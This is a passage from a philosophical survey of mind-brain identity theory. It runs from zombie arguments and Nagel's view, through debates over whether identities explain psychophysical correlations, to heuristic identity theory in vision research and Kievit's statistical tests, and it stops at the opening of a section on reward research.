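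One physicalist answer is that Zombie Mary does learn something. Katalin Balog had argued in 1999 that when a zombie says "I am phenomenally conscious", its words refer to a state of its brain, and what it says is true. It would have true beliefs about its own states, as we do about ours. A physical account of C could then explain both its knowledge and ours.

Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies who argue about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond the way they function. He thinks the one who denies it would be right. He grants that we may be able to conceive of creatures who have some other inner state, "schmonsciousness", that they know as intimately as we know our experiences. But he says that people who conceive of zombies are usually thinking of creatures with no rich inner life at all.

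Chalmers is probably right about what people conceive, and a materialist who concedes that zombies are conceivable will find it hard to disagree with him. Papineau's diagnosis offers a reply. If we can conceive of Φ without pain only because we don't really believe that they are the same, then we can learn little from what we can conceive about Zombie Mary. But a materialist who says this is relying on independent evidence for the identity, and is no longer defending it mainly by appeal to phenomenal concepts. Chalmers doesn't claim that the dilemma refutes the identity either. He thinks materialists would do best to accept a gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts too, and to treat that connection as a further identity that nobody can derive.

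### Nagel's necessary connection

Papineau and Chalmers agree that no one will ever deduce how Φ feels, but disagree about whether that is a problem. Thomas Nagel thinks they may be wrong to rule out a deduction. In *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002), he holds that the subjective features of experience are real and can't be reduced to anything else, but that their connection with the brain is necessary. He rejects both dualism and the attempt to define pain by its causal role.

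On his view, pain without Φ seems possible because of our concepts. We get our concept of pain from having pains and our concept of Φ from observing brains from the outside, and neither concept includes anything about the other. If pain and Φ are aspects of a single state, we would need a new concept of that state, from which we could work out both how it feels and how it looks to a physiologist. Someone who had this concept would find Φ without pain as incoherent as Papineau thinks we should find it now, and would understand why it is incoherent.

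A sealed can of gas gives some idea of what such a concept might do. Someone who knows nothing of molecules can easily imagine the gas getting hotter while its pressure stays the same, but someone who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can't. Temperature and pressure are both physical, though, and the explanation works because it describes structure and motion. If Chalmers is right that such descriptions imply nothing about experience, Nagel's concept would have to be of a different sort from any that physics now uses. With it, we could understand the identity of pain and Φ, not only accept it. But Nagel doesn't claim to have the concept, and until somebody finds it, a neuroscientist who has established the correlation can't use his proposal to tell whether Φ is the right state.

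## Does identity explain the correlations? (2005–2014)

Nobody has found the concept that Nagel hoped for, so materialists who hold that pain is Φ need some other reason to believe it. Many rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Some of them say the identity explains why pain and Φ always go together, while others say it explains further facts, such as how pain makes people pull their hands away from hot pans.

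### Two uses for an identity

Christopher Hill, in 1991, and later Brian McLaughlin started from the correlation itself. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. For every kind of experience, there is a kind of physical state such that a creature has the experience if and only if it is in that state. This is no accident, and it would still have held if things had gone differently.
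2. One possible explanation is that each kind of experience is identical with its physical state.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So each kind of experience is identical with its physical state.

The correlation in step 1 is stricter than a statistical correlation because it allows no exceptions. Height and weight are correlated statistically even though many short people are heavy. The brain-scanning studies of pain are far from establishing a correlation without exceptions. Hill and McLaughlin ask what we should conclude if neuroscientists one day establish one.

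Dualists can also accept step 1, which they explain by basic psychophysical laws. Identity theorists don't need such laws, because they hold that pain is Φ, so the two always occur together, just as Mark Twain was always where Samuel Clemens was.

Block and Stalnaker use identities differently, as premises in explanations. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their average kinetic energy falls. To explain why a pond freezes when it gets cold enough, we have to add that water is H₂O, that its temperature is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and that freezing is the formation of the lattice. Without these identities, we could know everything about the molecules and still be unable to explain why the pond froze. Block argues that we should accept them because doing so "gives us explanations that we would not otherwise have" and takes away none that we already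 have.

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig (2013), in *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication*, consider someone frightened by a sudden loud noise. Suppose neuroscientists can explain how activity N₁ in the auditory cortex causes activity N₂ in the orbitofrontal cortex, the area just above the eye sockets. If hearing the noise is N₁ and feeling afraid is N₂, the neuroscientists have also explained why the experience of hearing the noise causes fear.

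### Kim's objection

Kim had described this way of arguing as early as 1966. It holds that a correlation "cries out for an explanation", that the identity supplies one, and that it is nonsense to ask why the identity holds. Nearly forty years later, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he denied that the identity supplies any explanation. By then he thought that physicalism was nearly true, since beliefs and desires were probably physical but the felt qualities of experience were not.

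Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig reconstruct his objection to Hill and McLaughlin. Applied to pain, it goes like this:

1. A person is in pain if and only if that person is in pain. This is a truth of logic, and it needs no explanation.
2. Suppose that pain is Φ.
3. If two terms name the same thing, we can swap one for the other and still be stating the same fact.
4. Swap the second "pain" in line 1 for "Φ", and we get "a person is in pain if and only if that person is in state Φ".
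5. This is the correlation, and by line 3 it is the same fact as line 1. So it needs no explanation either.

If pain is Φ, there is no correlation left to explain, so we can't support the identity by saying it best explains the correlation.

Kim thought the same was true wherever an identity seems to explain something. Identities, he wrote, "serve only as rewrite rules". The French comics artist Jean Giraud also signed his work "Moebius". Suppose a geneticist has explained why Giraud was 1.75 metres tall, and someone asks why Moebius was 1.75 metres tall. We need only add that Moebius was Giraud. The genes explain the height, and the identity lets us restate the explanation using the other name. On Kim's view, the molecular theory alone likewise explains why the pond froze.

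Kim also appealed to scientific practice. He said that scientists explain correlations mainly by finding a single underlying process, such as electrons carrying both heat and charge through a metal, or a common cause, such as low pressure moving the barometer and bringing the storm. He thought it obvious that scientists do not generally explain a correlation by claiming that the two things are identical.

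Jared Bates replied in 2009 that the identity can't merely pass on an explanation of the correlation, because there was no earlier explanation to pass on. If pain is Φ, then Ann is in pain exactly when she is in state Φ. The same goes for everyone, so the correlation follows from the identity alone. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig answer that this is a limiting case, in which the identity rewrites a truth of logic that had no substantial explanation. In their view, the identity removes the need to explain the correlation but doesn't explain it. Block and Stalnaker had said something similar in 1999, so Kim agreed with two of his opponents on this point.

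### Facts under descriptions

Block's reply concerns line 3. People can know that a pond froze without knowing that a lattice formed, even though the freezing was the formation of the lattice. Block says that explanation, like knowledge, depends on how we describe a fact. He allows that Kim is right if explanation relates facts regardless of how we describe them. But in the ordinary sense of explanation, we can explain why the lattice formed without explaining why the pond froze.

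Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, thinks this account coherently describes how an identity could explain something but doesn't show that any identity gives the *best* explanation. A law can also take us from a description of Ann's brain to a description of her pain, so Block's reply lets the dualist's laws explain as well as identities. Chalmers and Jackson had already argued that identities and the dualist's laws play the same explanatory role.

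Hohwy (2011), in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, avoids Kim's objection by trying to explain the *evidence* for a correlation rather than the correlation itself. Even if pain is Φ, a scanner and a patient's reports need not agree thirty times running, since either could be wrong. The identity is one explanation of that agreement. Others are that Φ and pain have a common cause, that a basic law connects them, or that God arranged for them to match. Hohwy thinks researchers can compare these explanations and that identity is the best of them.

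### Thirty scans

We can use probabilities to see how much the agreement shows. Suppose that researchers test a volunteer thirty times, recording each time whether Φ occurs and whether the volunteer reports pain, and that the two match every time. Consider three hypotheses:

- Pain is Φ, so they were bound to match.
- A strict law links pain with Φ, so again they were bound to match.
- Pain and Φ have nothing to do with each other, and each match was a coincidence with a probability of 1/2.

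Under the third hypothesis, the probability of thirty matches is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion. To apply Bayes's theorem, we multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The starting probabilities are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of thirty matches | Final probability |
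|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 15% | 1 | 75% |
| Law | 5% | 1 | 25% |
| Coincidence | 80% | about 1 in 1.07 billion | about 4 in a billion |

The scans have nearly ruled out coincidence and made identity and the law each five times as probable as before. Identity is therefore still three times as probable as the law. If a dualist had started with 5 per cent for identity and 15 per cent for the law, the final figures would be reversed. A thousand more matches would not change the ratio in either case.

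Hypotheses that predict different results are easier to separate. Suppose someone suggests that a process in the thalamus causes both Φ and pain. Researchers could test this by using a drug to suppress Φ while leaving the thalamus alone. Pain should stop if it is Φ, but continue if the thalamus causes both, though we might allow a 1 in 10 chance that the drug stops it in some other way. If pain stops in three independent trials, the odds shift by a factor of 1,000 (10³) in favour of identity over a common cause. Hohwy uses evidence of this kind to argue against a common cause. But a dualist who thinks that Φ produces pain by a law also expects pain to stop, so these trials don't distinguish identity from such a law.

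A dualist who leaves open how strict the law is could lose a little support to identity. If half of the law hypothesis's 5 per cent goes to loose laws that hold only 95 per cent of the time, the probability of thirty straight matches under those laws is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. The average for the law hypothesis is then about 0.61, and the odds shift towards identity by a factor of about 1.6. More matches would bring the factor closer to 2 but never above it, because the strict law makes the same predictions as identity.

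Hohwy's case against basic laws is weaker than his case against a common cause. He says that pain and Φ occur at the same time, whereas a cause would come first. But a law can relate things at a single moment, as the gas law does with pressure and temperature. He also repeats Smart's complaint that such laws would fit badly with the rest of science. That is a reason to give them a low starting probability, whatever the scans show.

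Woodward thinks that if the evidence supports identity and the law equally, the fact that identity would explain it better is no reason to favor identity. He cites a more exact version of this view from William Roche and Elliott Sober. They hold that once we know the thirty results, learning that a hypothesis would explain them if it were true does not make it more probable.

The example also assumes that the researchers can tell when someone is in pain. Hohwy illustrates the problem with two imaginary particles, snarks and boojums. Physicists can detect snarks in several ways, but they can detect boojums only from a certain kind of vapour trail. Snarks and these trails always occur together, so the physicists conclude that boojums are snarks. Then somebody points out that some of the trails might not contain boojums. If most of them don't, the physicists have no evidence that boojums occur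 with snarks, and they can't use the trails to check. Hohwy treats the privacy of experience as the same kind of obstacle. A doubt about any one way of telling that someone is in pain matters less when there are more independent ways to tell.

### Many identities or many laws

The scans fit identity and the law equally well, so Hill and McLaughlin appeal to simplicity. They argue that identity is simpler because it adds no basic laws to those scientists already accept and involves only physical properties.

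The first advantage faces Brandt's objection that an identity theorist may need as many identities as a dualist needs laws. A dualist like Chalmers hopes for a few general laws, but an identity theorist can match each law with an identity. If the dualist says that any system organised in a certain way has a certain kind of experience, the identity theorist can say that having this experience just is being organised in that way. Anything that reduces the number of laws reduces the number of identities equally, so the number of principles can't decide between the two views.

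Identity theory still posits fewer kinds of thing than its rivals. Melnyk, in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review of Kim's book, thinks this is enough to answer Kim. An identity can make an explanation more economical, and so better than its rivals, without adding any explanatory force. Melnyk also suggests dropping the appeal to explanation. On Philip Kitcher's account, a hypothesis gains support by fitting the data and keeping down the number of entities and laws that we have to treat as basic, so an identity can gain support without explaining anything.

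Both suggestions avoid Kim's objection, but they would persuade only someone who already thinks that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Hill and McLaughlin's argument then amounts to Smart's appeal to simplicity, supported by a better-established correlation.

### Trivial or brute

Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think that Hill and McLaughlin's argument has a deeper problem, because the reasons given for claiming that identities need no explaining also apply to correlations. Papineau argued that if pain is Φ, the fact that pain is Φ is only the fact that Φ is Φ. But by the same reasoning, the fact that pain occurs if and only if Φ occurs is only the fact that Φ occurs if and only if Φ occurs. Hill argued that true identities could not have been false. But if pain is Φ, the correlation could not have been false either.

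If materialists accept any of these reasons, the correlation needs no explanation and can't support the identity. If they reject them all, the identity needs an explanation as much as the correlation does. Type-B materialists say that nobody can give one, so their identities are brute facts like the dualist's laws. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig suspect that any argument that excuses materialists from explaining the identity will also excuse them from explaining the correlation, and they leave it to materialists to find an exception. Hohwy's version may be one, since the agreement between a scanner and a patient's reports is not trivial on any view.

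Morris had already argued that identity theorists can't say both that identities explain things and that it makes no sense to ask why an identity holds. Suppose Ann is in pain because she is in state Φ and pain is Φ. The identity takes us from one description to another. But then we can also explain why Mark Twain was Sam Clemens, because Twain was Samuel Langhorne and Samuel Langhorne was Clemens. That explanation seems feeble, not least because we could reorder the same three statements to explain one of the others, but we can also reverse "there is water here because there is H₂O here". Anyone who accepts the explanation about water therefore has no good reason to reject the one about Twain.

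Morris doesn't think this does the identity theory much harm. Levine takes the fact that we can sensibly ask why pain is Φ as a sign that the two are distinct. But if we can sensibly ask for an explanation of any informative identity, it is no such sign. Levine would then have to show that the question about pain goes further than the question about water, perhaps by appealing to the explanatory gap, which he finds for pain but not for heat. *Symposium on Bernard Molyneux, "The Logic of Mind-Body Identification"* describes another possibility. Molyneux thinks we find it hard to see how a throbbing pain could be nothing but neural activity because of what logic requires of anyone who proposes an identity, not because our concepts of experience are peculiar.

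Whether identities have explanations is still disputed. In 2008 Kim argued that truths that could not have been false have no explanation, because nothing special about this world makes them true. *Are identities unexplainable?*, a more recent paper, finds this inconclusive and argues that some identities do have explanations, though not causal ones. The fact that only Bruce Wayne could afford the gadgets is evidence that he is Batman, but it doesn't explain why he is. Better candidates are principles that specify when things of a certain sort are identical. A standard example, from the logician Gottlob Frege, is that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. If someone asks why the direction of one railway track is the direction of another, "because the tracks are parallel" seems to be an explanation.

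An explanation like that for pain would need a principle for deciding when an experience and a brain state are the same, without assuming which pairs are. Nobody has found one that both sides accept. The paper claims only that some identities have explanations, so it leaves open whether an identity between pain and a brain state would have one.

### What scientists identify, and why

McLaughlin disputed Kim's claim that scientists don't explain correlations by identifying things. He said that Maxwell's "bold conjecture" that light is an electromagnetic wave explained why the two are always found in the same places and have the same speed and refractive indices. Eronen accepts the example but thinks it shows that Maxwell identified the two because their speeds matched. The fact that light and electromagnetic waves always occur together played no part in Maxwell's reasoning, Eronen thinks,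 and would never have been enough to justify the identity.

Eronen gives another example, from research on the retina. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick described unusual cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light, and more strongly to brighter light. They made up less than 1 per cent of the ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain. Much later, other researchers found ganglion cells in mammals that contain the pigment melanopsin and respond to light even without signals from the rods and cones. These make up about 1 to 3 per cent of ganglion cells, and they also respond sluggishly, and more strongly to brighter light. Eronen thinks it extremely likely that the two groups are the same cells, but he calls the identity a hypothesis because researchers hadn't yet shown that each group has all the properties of the other.

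In both cases, scientists proposed an identity because two things had similar properties, and the identity gave them something to test. If the cells are the same, anything true of one group has to be true of the other. Eronen finds neither feature in Hill and McLaughlin's argument. They propose the identity to explain why pain and Φ occur together, and they don't expect any experiment to distinguish it from its rivals.

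He also argues that when two properties always occur together, they usually aren't identical. Every particle with half-integer spin is a fermion and vice versa, but he doesn't regard these as one property. Fermions are particles whose joint quantum state changes sign when two of them swap places, and a theorem of relativistic quantum theory shows that particles with half-integer spin behave this way. The theorem explains the correlation well without identifying the two properties. Brandon Towl also questions the inference from correlation to identity by looking at how neuroscientists explain the correlations they find.

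Eronen argues that water's being H₂O doesn't explain why water is present wherever H₂O is, though it might seem obvious that it does. Once we know that water is H₂O, the question of why the two occur together never comes up. Someone who knew only that they occur together could at most propose the identity and start testing it.

Eronen says he has no argument against the identity theory, only against this way of supporting it. He seems right, but he may underestimate what pain and Φ could have in common. He says that phenomenal properties resist causal analysis, so they can share little with brain states besides time and place. But pains also vary in intensity and unpleasantness, and the hypnosis experiments that Polger and Sufka describe suggest that brain activity can vary to match. If Φ matched pain in many such respects, the evidence would be more like that about the retinal cells. A dualist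 could still say that a law makes the two match.

### What pain does

Block and Stalnaker's use of identity holds up better. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think the strongest argument of this kind starts from the effects of experience. This is Papineau's version of Lewis's argument that pain must be physical because it has physical effects. Papineau makes explicit the premise that these effects don't have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

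Bates pointed out that we can turn this into an inference to the best explanation, on which identity best explains how conscious states can have physical effects. Kim's objection doesn't apply to this version. If pain is Φ, "pain made Ann pull her hand away" becomes "Φ made Ann pull her hand away", which is not a truth of logic. Physiologists would explain it by tracing how Φ activates the muscles of her arm. Dualists have more trouble, because they have to say that pain does nothing, that a non-physical cause acts on the body, or that Ann's movement has two causes. The argument also doesn't depend on counting laws. Lewis remarked that his own version was therefore unaffected by Brandt's complaint about economy.

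Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think that this success creates a problem for type-B materialists. If we know what pain does, we can describe it as the state that has those effects. Neuroscientists can then find which brain state has them, and the identity follows, as in Lewis's argument. This is type-A materialism, and type-B materialists deny that anyone can derive the identity from what pain does. They could answer that we learn what pain does by observation, just as we learned that smoking causes cancer, which is no part of what "smoking" means. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig say that we know the effects of pain from everyday psychology, and it isn't clear that everything in everyday psychology belongs to the concept.

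The argument may also prove less than identity. Melnyk objects to the principle behind the premise about separate causes, which Kim also uses. Five whiskies were enough to make Melnyk tipsy, and so was the alcohol in them. The whiskies weren't pure alcohol, so the two aren't identical, but nobody thinks he got tipsy from two separate causes. In the same way, pain and Φ might both cause Ann's movement without being identical, as long as Φ realises the pain. Pain would still be physical in a broad sense, but the argument would not show that pain is Φ.

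The premise most in dispute is that pain has effects. An epiphenomenalist also expects Ann to feel pain and then pull her hand away, because Φ causes both, so watching her do it doesn't tell us whether the pain played any part. The argument is persuasive because most people are far more confident that pain makes them do things than they are of any theory about simplicity. Kim himself gave up part of the premise. He thought the similarities and differences between experiences have effects, but how an experience feels in itself does not. On his view, the difference between how ripe and unripe tomatoes look can help someone pick the ripe ones, but the redness that person experiences has no effect.

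## Identity claims as working hypotheses in brain research (1999–2017)

Hill, McLaughlin and Kim argued about what neuroscientists could conclude once they had established that pain and Φ always occur together. The American philosophers William Bechtel and Robert McCauley thought that scientists rarely work in that order. In *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)* (1999), they argued that scientists often propose an identity early, when the evidence is still limited, and use it to decide what to investigate next. They called their view heuristic identity theory (HIT), a heuristic being a rough guide to discovery that may turn out to be wrong. According to HIT, an identity claim is a premise of research, justified by its success in helping researchers explain and predict things.

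McCauley had sketched the idea much earlier, in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing* (1981), a criticism of the philosopher Robert Causey. Causey hoped to explain the theories of each science by those of a more basic one, with identities connecting the two. He thought it natural to suppose that the connections scientists still couldn't explain, after explaining as many as they could, were identities. McCauley objected that nobody can be sure a connection is beyond explanation, since new theories regularly explain what had seemed inexplicable. He thought many scientists instead assume a proposed identity holds "until empirical research clearly indicates otherwise".

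### How an identity sets research tasks

The method, like Eronen's example of the retinal cells, depends on the principle that identical things share all their properties, which logicians call the indiscernibility of identicals. The converse, that things that share all their properties are identical, is less useful to researchers because nobody can check all the properties of anything.

Suppose a detective suspects that the gardener is the burglar. The burglar left size-eleven footprints, so the gardener should wear size eleven. The gardener has a key to the cellar, so the burglar may have come in that way, and the detective should check the cellar door for fingerprints. A detective who knew only that the burglaries happen on the gardener's workdays would have less reason to measure his boots, since the gardener might just be leaving the gate open for someone else.

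Neuroscientists who suppose that a mental process is a certain brain process can treat each finding about one as a prediction about the other. In *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* (2001), McCauley and Bechtel say that scientists propose identities because the psychological and neural descriptions don't yet match. Each mismatch gives them something to investigate. They may end up rejecting the identity, or they may correct one or both descriptions.

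This can look circular, because researchers use the identity to construct the explanations that are supposed to justify it. Ager, Aronson and Weingard raised this objection to Causey in 1974. McCauley answered that identities are hypotheses, and that scientists judge them by how well the theories that contain them explain things. The circle would be vicious only if assuming the identity guaranteed that the explanations would succeed, and they can still fail to fit the evidence.

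### From one visual centre to two pathways

Bechtel and McCauley's main example is a century of research on vision. In the second half of the nineteenth century, researchers were looking for the part of the brain responsible for sight. Theodor Meynert traced nerve fibres from the eyes through the thalamus to the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, and doctors found that strokes there damaged people's sight. Most researchers therefore identified vision with the activity of the occipital lobe. The Scottish neurologist David Ferrier, who had damaged and electrically stimulated the brains of monkeys, instead placed vision further forward, in the angular gyrus.

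If the occipital lobe is responsible for vision, its layout might correspond to the layout of what people see. In 1893 Salomen Henschen compared injuries to the lobe with the patches in which patients were blind and drew a map, but he had it the wrong way round. Better evidence came from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which a new type of Russian bullet left some soldiers blind in only part of their visual field. Tatsuji Inouye compared their wounds with the blind parts and worked out which part of the lobe served which part of the field. Gordon Holmes and William Lister improved the map by studying soldiers wounded in the First World War, and in 1941 Talbot and Marshall confirmed it with electrical recordings from cats and monkeys. The map was strong evidence against Ferrier.

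It still didn't explain how the occipital lobe processes what the eyes send it. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler had described cells in the retina and thalamus that respond to light in the centre of a small patch of the visual field and fall quiet when the light is in the surrounding ring, or the reverse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in his laboratory, looked for similar cells in the occipital lobe and didn't find them, but discovered by accident that the cells there responded to bars. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells responded to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a larger patch, and sometimes only if it was moving in a certain direction.

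This strengthened the case that the area was visual and also showed that it could not be the whole of vision, since there is far more to seeing than detecting bars. Hubel and Wiesel themselves wrote in 1968 that their cells represented "a very elementary stage" in the handling of complex forms. Researchers now call the area V1, for primary visual cortex, and by 1980 they had found many others that do visual work:

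| Area | What researchers found there | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | A second map of the visual field | Cowey, 1964 |
| V3 | A third map | Hubel and Wiesel, 1965 |
| V4 | Cells that respond to the wavelength of light | Zeki, 1973 |
| V5, also called MT | Cells that respond to motion in a particular direction | Zeki, 1974 |
| TE and TEO, in the temporal lobe | Cells that respond to particular shapes | Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972 |
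| Posterior parietal cortex | Cells that respond to where an object is | Goldberg and Robinson, 1980 |

When "vision is the activity of V1" turned out to be false, researchers replaced it with several more detailed identities, such as "processing wavelength is the activity of V4." In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that two pathways lead out of V1. In their account, the ventral pathway runs through V4 into the temporal lobe and identifies objects, while the dorsal pathway runs through V2 and MT into the parietal lobe and locates them. Later researchers disputed these roles, but most kept the idea of two partly separate streams. By 1994 researchers had counted at least 33 visual areas.

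Psychologists then used the neural findings to revise their theories. James Gibson had argued that we see the layout of our surroundings directly, whereas others thought that perception involves inference. In 1989 the psychologist Ulric Neisser suggested that Gibson was right about the dorsal pathway and his opponents about the ventral one. Neisser's theory also created a new mismatch, because he thought that the "where" system had evolved more recently than the "what" system, while Livingstone and Hubel had argued for the opposite order. McCauley and Bechtel contrast this work with the tradition that David Marr founded, which analysed vision as information processing with little reference to the brain. They say that Marr's tradition failed to discover some of the main ideas that now guide research.

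Most of these recordings came from cats and monkeys, and Bechtel and McCauley use this to answer Putnam's objection about octopuses. Neuroscientists routinely identify the same area in different species, despite differences in brain shape. This is a good answer for mammals, but for the octopus they can only suggest that researchers might yet find shared mechanisms, because evolution tends to reuse existing ones.

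### The reply to Kim

Kim had objected that any evidence for an identity is equally evidence for a correlation. McCauley and Bechtel call this an uncontroversial point of logic and say it would settle the matter if only confirmation counted. They have two replies, and in 1999 they stress that the objection requires identity theorists to prove each identity beyond doubt, which no scientist can do for any identity. They accuse their opponents of reviving verificationism, the discredited doctrine that a claim means no more than the observations that would verify it.

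Their other reply is that identities and correlations have different uses in research. A correlation summarises some observations, while proposing an identity leads researchers to ask what else would then be true. If the activity of V4 *is* the processing of wavelength, for example, particular kinds of damage to V4 should cause particular abnormalities in people's experience of colour. Successful predictions support the identity indirectly, and scientists gradually come to rely on it, though it always remains a conjecture. McCauley and Bechtel point out that researchers still disagree about whether V4 is mainly concerned with colour.

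McCauley and Bechtel also apply heuristic identity theory (HIT) to the explanatory gap. Chalmers had complained that neuroscientists don't explain why brain processes should give rise to experience. McCauley and Bechtel answer that he creates the problem himself by describing the neuroscientists' claims as correlations. On HIT, brain processes "give rise to the experience, because they are the experience". They judge the identity by how much it explains.

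Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017), in *HIT and brain reward function*, argue that the reply about certainty misses the point, because a critic may be asking only for some reason to accept an identity rather than just a correlation, not for proof beyond doubt. A one-to-one match between mental states and brain states doesn't provide that reason, since each passport also matches one number without being a number. Wright and colleagues seem right, since Kim asked what the identity adds to the correlation.

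The reply about research does answer Kim's question: an identity gives researchers more to look for. But a hypothesis can be useful and false. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while assuming that heat is a fluid, caloric, that passes through the engine without loss. His limit is still correct, though heat is not a fluid. Bechtel and McCauley could reply that physicists discovered this in the way HIT describes. If heat were a fluid stored in bodies, a body should eventually run out of it, but friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. The identity of heat with caloric failed because observers could check this consequence and found it false. "Pain is Φ" also has consequences that researchers can check, and checking them can show that Φ is the wrong brain process. As with the thirty scans, though, these checks cannot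 distinguish the identity from a strict law.

### Whether the success carries over to experience

In the vision case, researchers identified one description of a function with another. Detecting a bar, sorting light by wavelength and locating an object are all functions, and finding the cells that perform them is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense. He could accept every one of these identities and still ask why any of this processing comes with an experience of red.

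Chalmers could claim the same successes for his own view. His law of structural coherence lets researchers predict experience from findings about how the brain handles information. A dualist who accepts that law expects, as confidently as an identity theorist does, that damage to V4 will disturb colour experience. So the best argument that heuristic identity theory (HIT) has against correlations, that they don't suggest what to look for next, is weaker against laws.

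The best case for HIT is that experience was part of the evidence all along. Inouye's map connected wounds with gaps in what soldiers could see, and McCauley and Bechtel's prediction about V4 concerns the colours people experience, not only the wavelengths they can sort. Researchers have made similar progress on pain. If they had begun with the hypothesis that pain is activity in the somatosensory cortex's body map, the stroke patient who felt something unpleasant but couldn't locate it or describe it as pain would have shown that this was too simple. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings showed in the same way that V1 was not the whole of vision. The obvious revision is to identify a pain's intensity and location with activity in one region and its unpleasantness with activity in another. If researchers kept doing this until every feature that people can describe had a neural counterpart, it would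 be hard to see what role a pain separate from that activity would play.

The best opposing argument starts from the same method. A mismatch gives researchers a task only if they know what would count as finding the missing property. If people say that a pain throbs, physiologists can look for neural activity that rises and falls at the same rate. But pains also hurt, and because of the gap Levine described, physiologists don't know what to look for in Φ that would match the hurting.

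A supporter of HIT can say that if pain is Φ then Φ hurts, so there is nothing further to explain. That is correct if the identity is true, but then the identity settles the question instead of guiding research into it. The record of vision research gives scientists studying the structure of experience good reason to assume identities before anyone has proved them. It gives them much less help with why there is any experience. Experiments that try to separate what the brain processes from what the person consciously sees address that problem more directly.

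### One hidden variable behind four measurements

In 2011 the Dutch psychologist Rogier Kievit and several colleagues proposed testing the identity theory with statistics. They see the relation between mind and brain as a measurement problem, a position Kievit (2014) also defends in *Turtles all the way down*. Psychologists infer intelligence, personality and pain from test scores and answers, and neuroscientists also measure brain activity only indirectly. If a mental state and a brain state are identical, the psychological and neural measurements are all imperfect measurements of the same thing.

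Kievit and his colleagues expressed this as a model with one hidden variable. Each measurement has a *loading*, its correlation with the hidden variable. If the errors in the measurements are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two measurements is the product of their loadings. Suppose that researchers measure pain in four ways: a number from 0 to 10 (loading 0.8), a mark on a line (0.7), a brain scan (0.6) and an electrical recording from the scalp (0.5). The model then implies these correlations:

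| | Mark on a line | Brain scan | Electrical recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 10 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mark on a line | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Brain scan | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four measurements into two pairs. For each, multiply the two correlations:

- Number with line, scan with recording: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Number with scan, line with recording: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
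- Number with recording, line with scan: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product multiplies the same four loadings, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, in a different order, so the three products are equal whatever the loadings are. Researchers can calculate the products from their data without observing the hidden variable, and if the products differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong. If pain and Φ were instead two variables with a correlation of 0.9, each correlation between a rating and a brain measurement would be a tenth smaller. The first product would still be 0.168, but the other two would fall to about 0.136.

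So the data can count against the identity, but they can't establish it, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the hidden variable is. Suppose the researchers cause the pain with heat pulses of varying strength. A stronger pulse raises people's ratings and, separately, increases the activity that the scanner and the electrodes detect. If the strength of the pulse has the same four loadings, all six correlations and all three products will be the same. The hidden variable is then the heat, a common cause of two different things. A strict law connecting pain with Φ would produce the same numbers.

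Kievit and his colleagues compared the identity model with one for *supervenience*, the view that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically, although people with different brains may be in the same mental state. In this model, several brain measurements jointly determine the hidden variable, which the psychological measurements reflect. The brain measurements needn't be closely related to one another. If the scan and the recording correlated at only 0.10, the first product would drop to 0.056 while the other two stayed at 0.168. That would rule out the identity model but not the supervenience model, which requires only the last two to be equal.

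A follow-up study by Kievit's group, *Intelligence and the brain* (2012), fitted models of this kind to scores on a standard intelligence test and scans of eight brain regions. In the best-fitting model, the regions jointly determine general intelligence. Kievit's thesis concluded that supervenience fits both theory and data best. This result shows little about pain, because the scans measured the brain's tissue and wiring, and an identity theorist who says that pain is a process in the brain has no reason to think that intelligence is the size or structure of eight regions.

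Bechtel, with Daniel Burnston and Benjamin Sheredos, replied to the 2011 proposal that year. They agreed that philosophical views about mind and brain should matter to neuroscientists, but objected that the models account only for correlations between measurements. On their view, explaining something requires describing it well and then finding the mechanism responsible for it, including its parts and what they do. We can't learn from the number 0.168 how a burn leads someone to say "seven". They also thought that supervenience is a poor guide to research. If people's brains work differently when they do the same task, a researcher who assumes identity will look for a psychological difference that goes with the neural one, while a researcher content with supervenience has no reason to.

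The objection is right about explanation, and it is supported by the fact that the model cannot be used to distinguish an identity from a common cause. But Kievit's approach has one advantage over HIT, because it specifies in advance which results would count against the identity. Under HIT, researchers who find a mismatch can revise the identity, the psychology or the neuroscience, and Bechtel and McCauley give no rule for choosing.

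### The pleasure centre

Bechtel and McCauley make a historical claim, that scientists commonly propose identities early, but by 2017 its supporters had worked out only a few cases. Wright and colleagues tested the claim on research into how the brain processes reward. They expected this to be a good case for heuristic identity theory (HIT) because the research had a clear beginning and connected brain states with psychological ones from the start.

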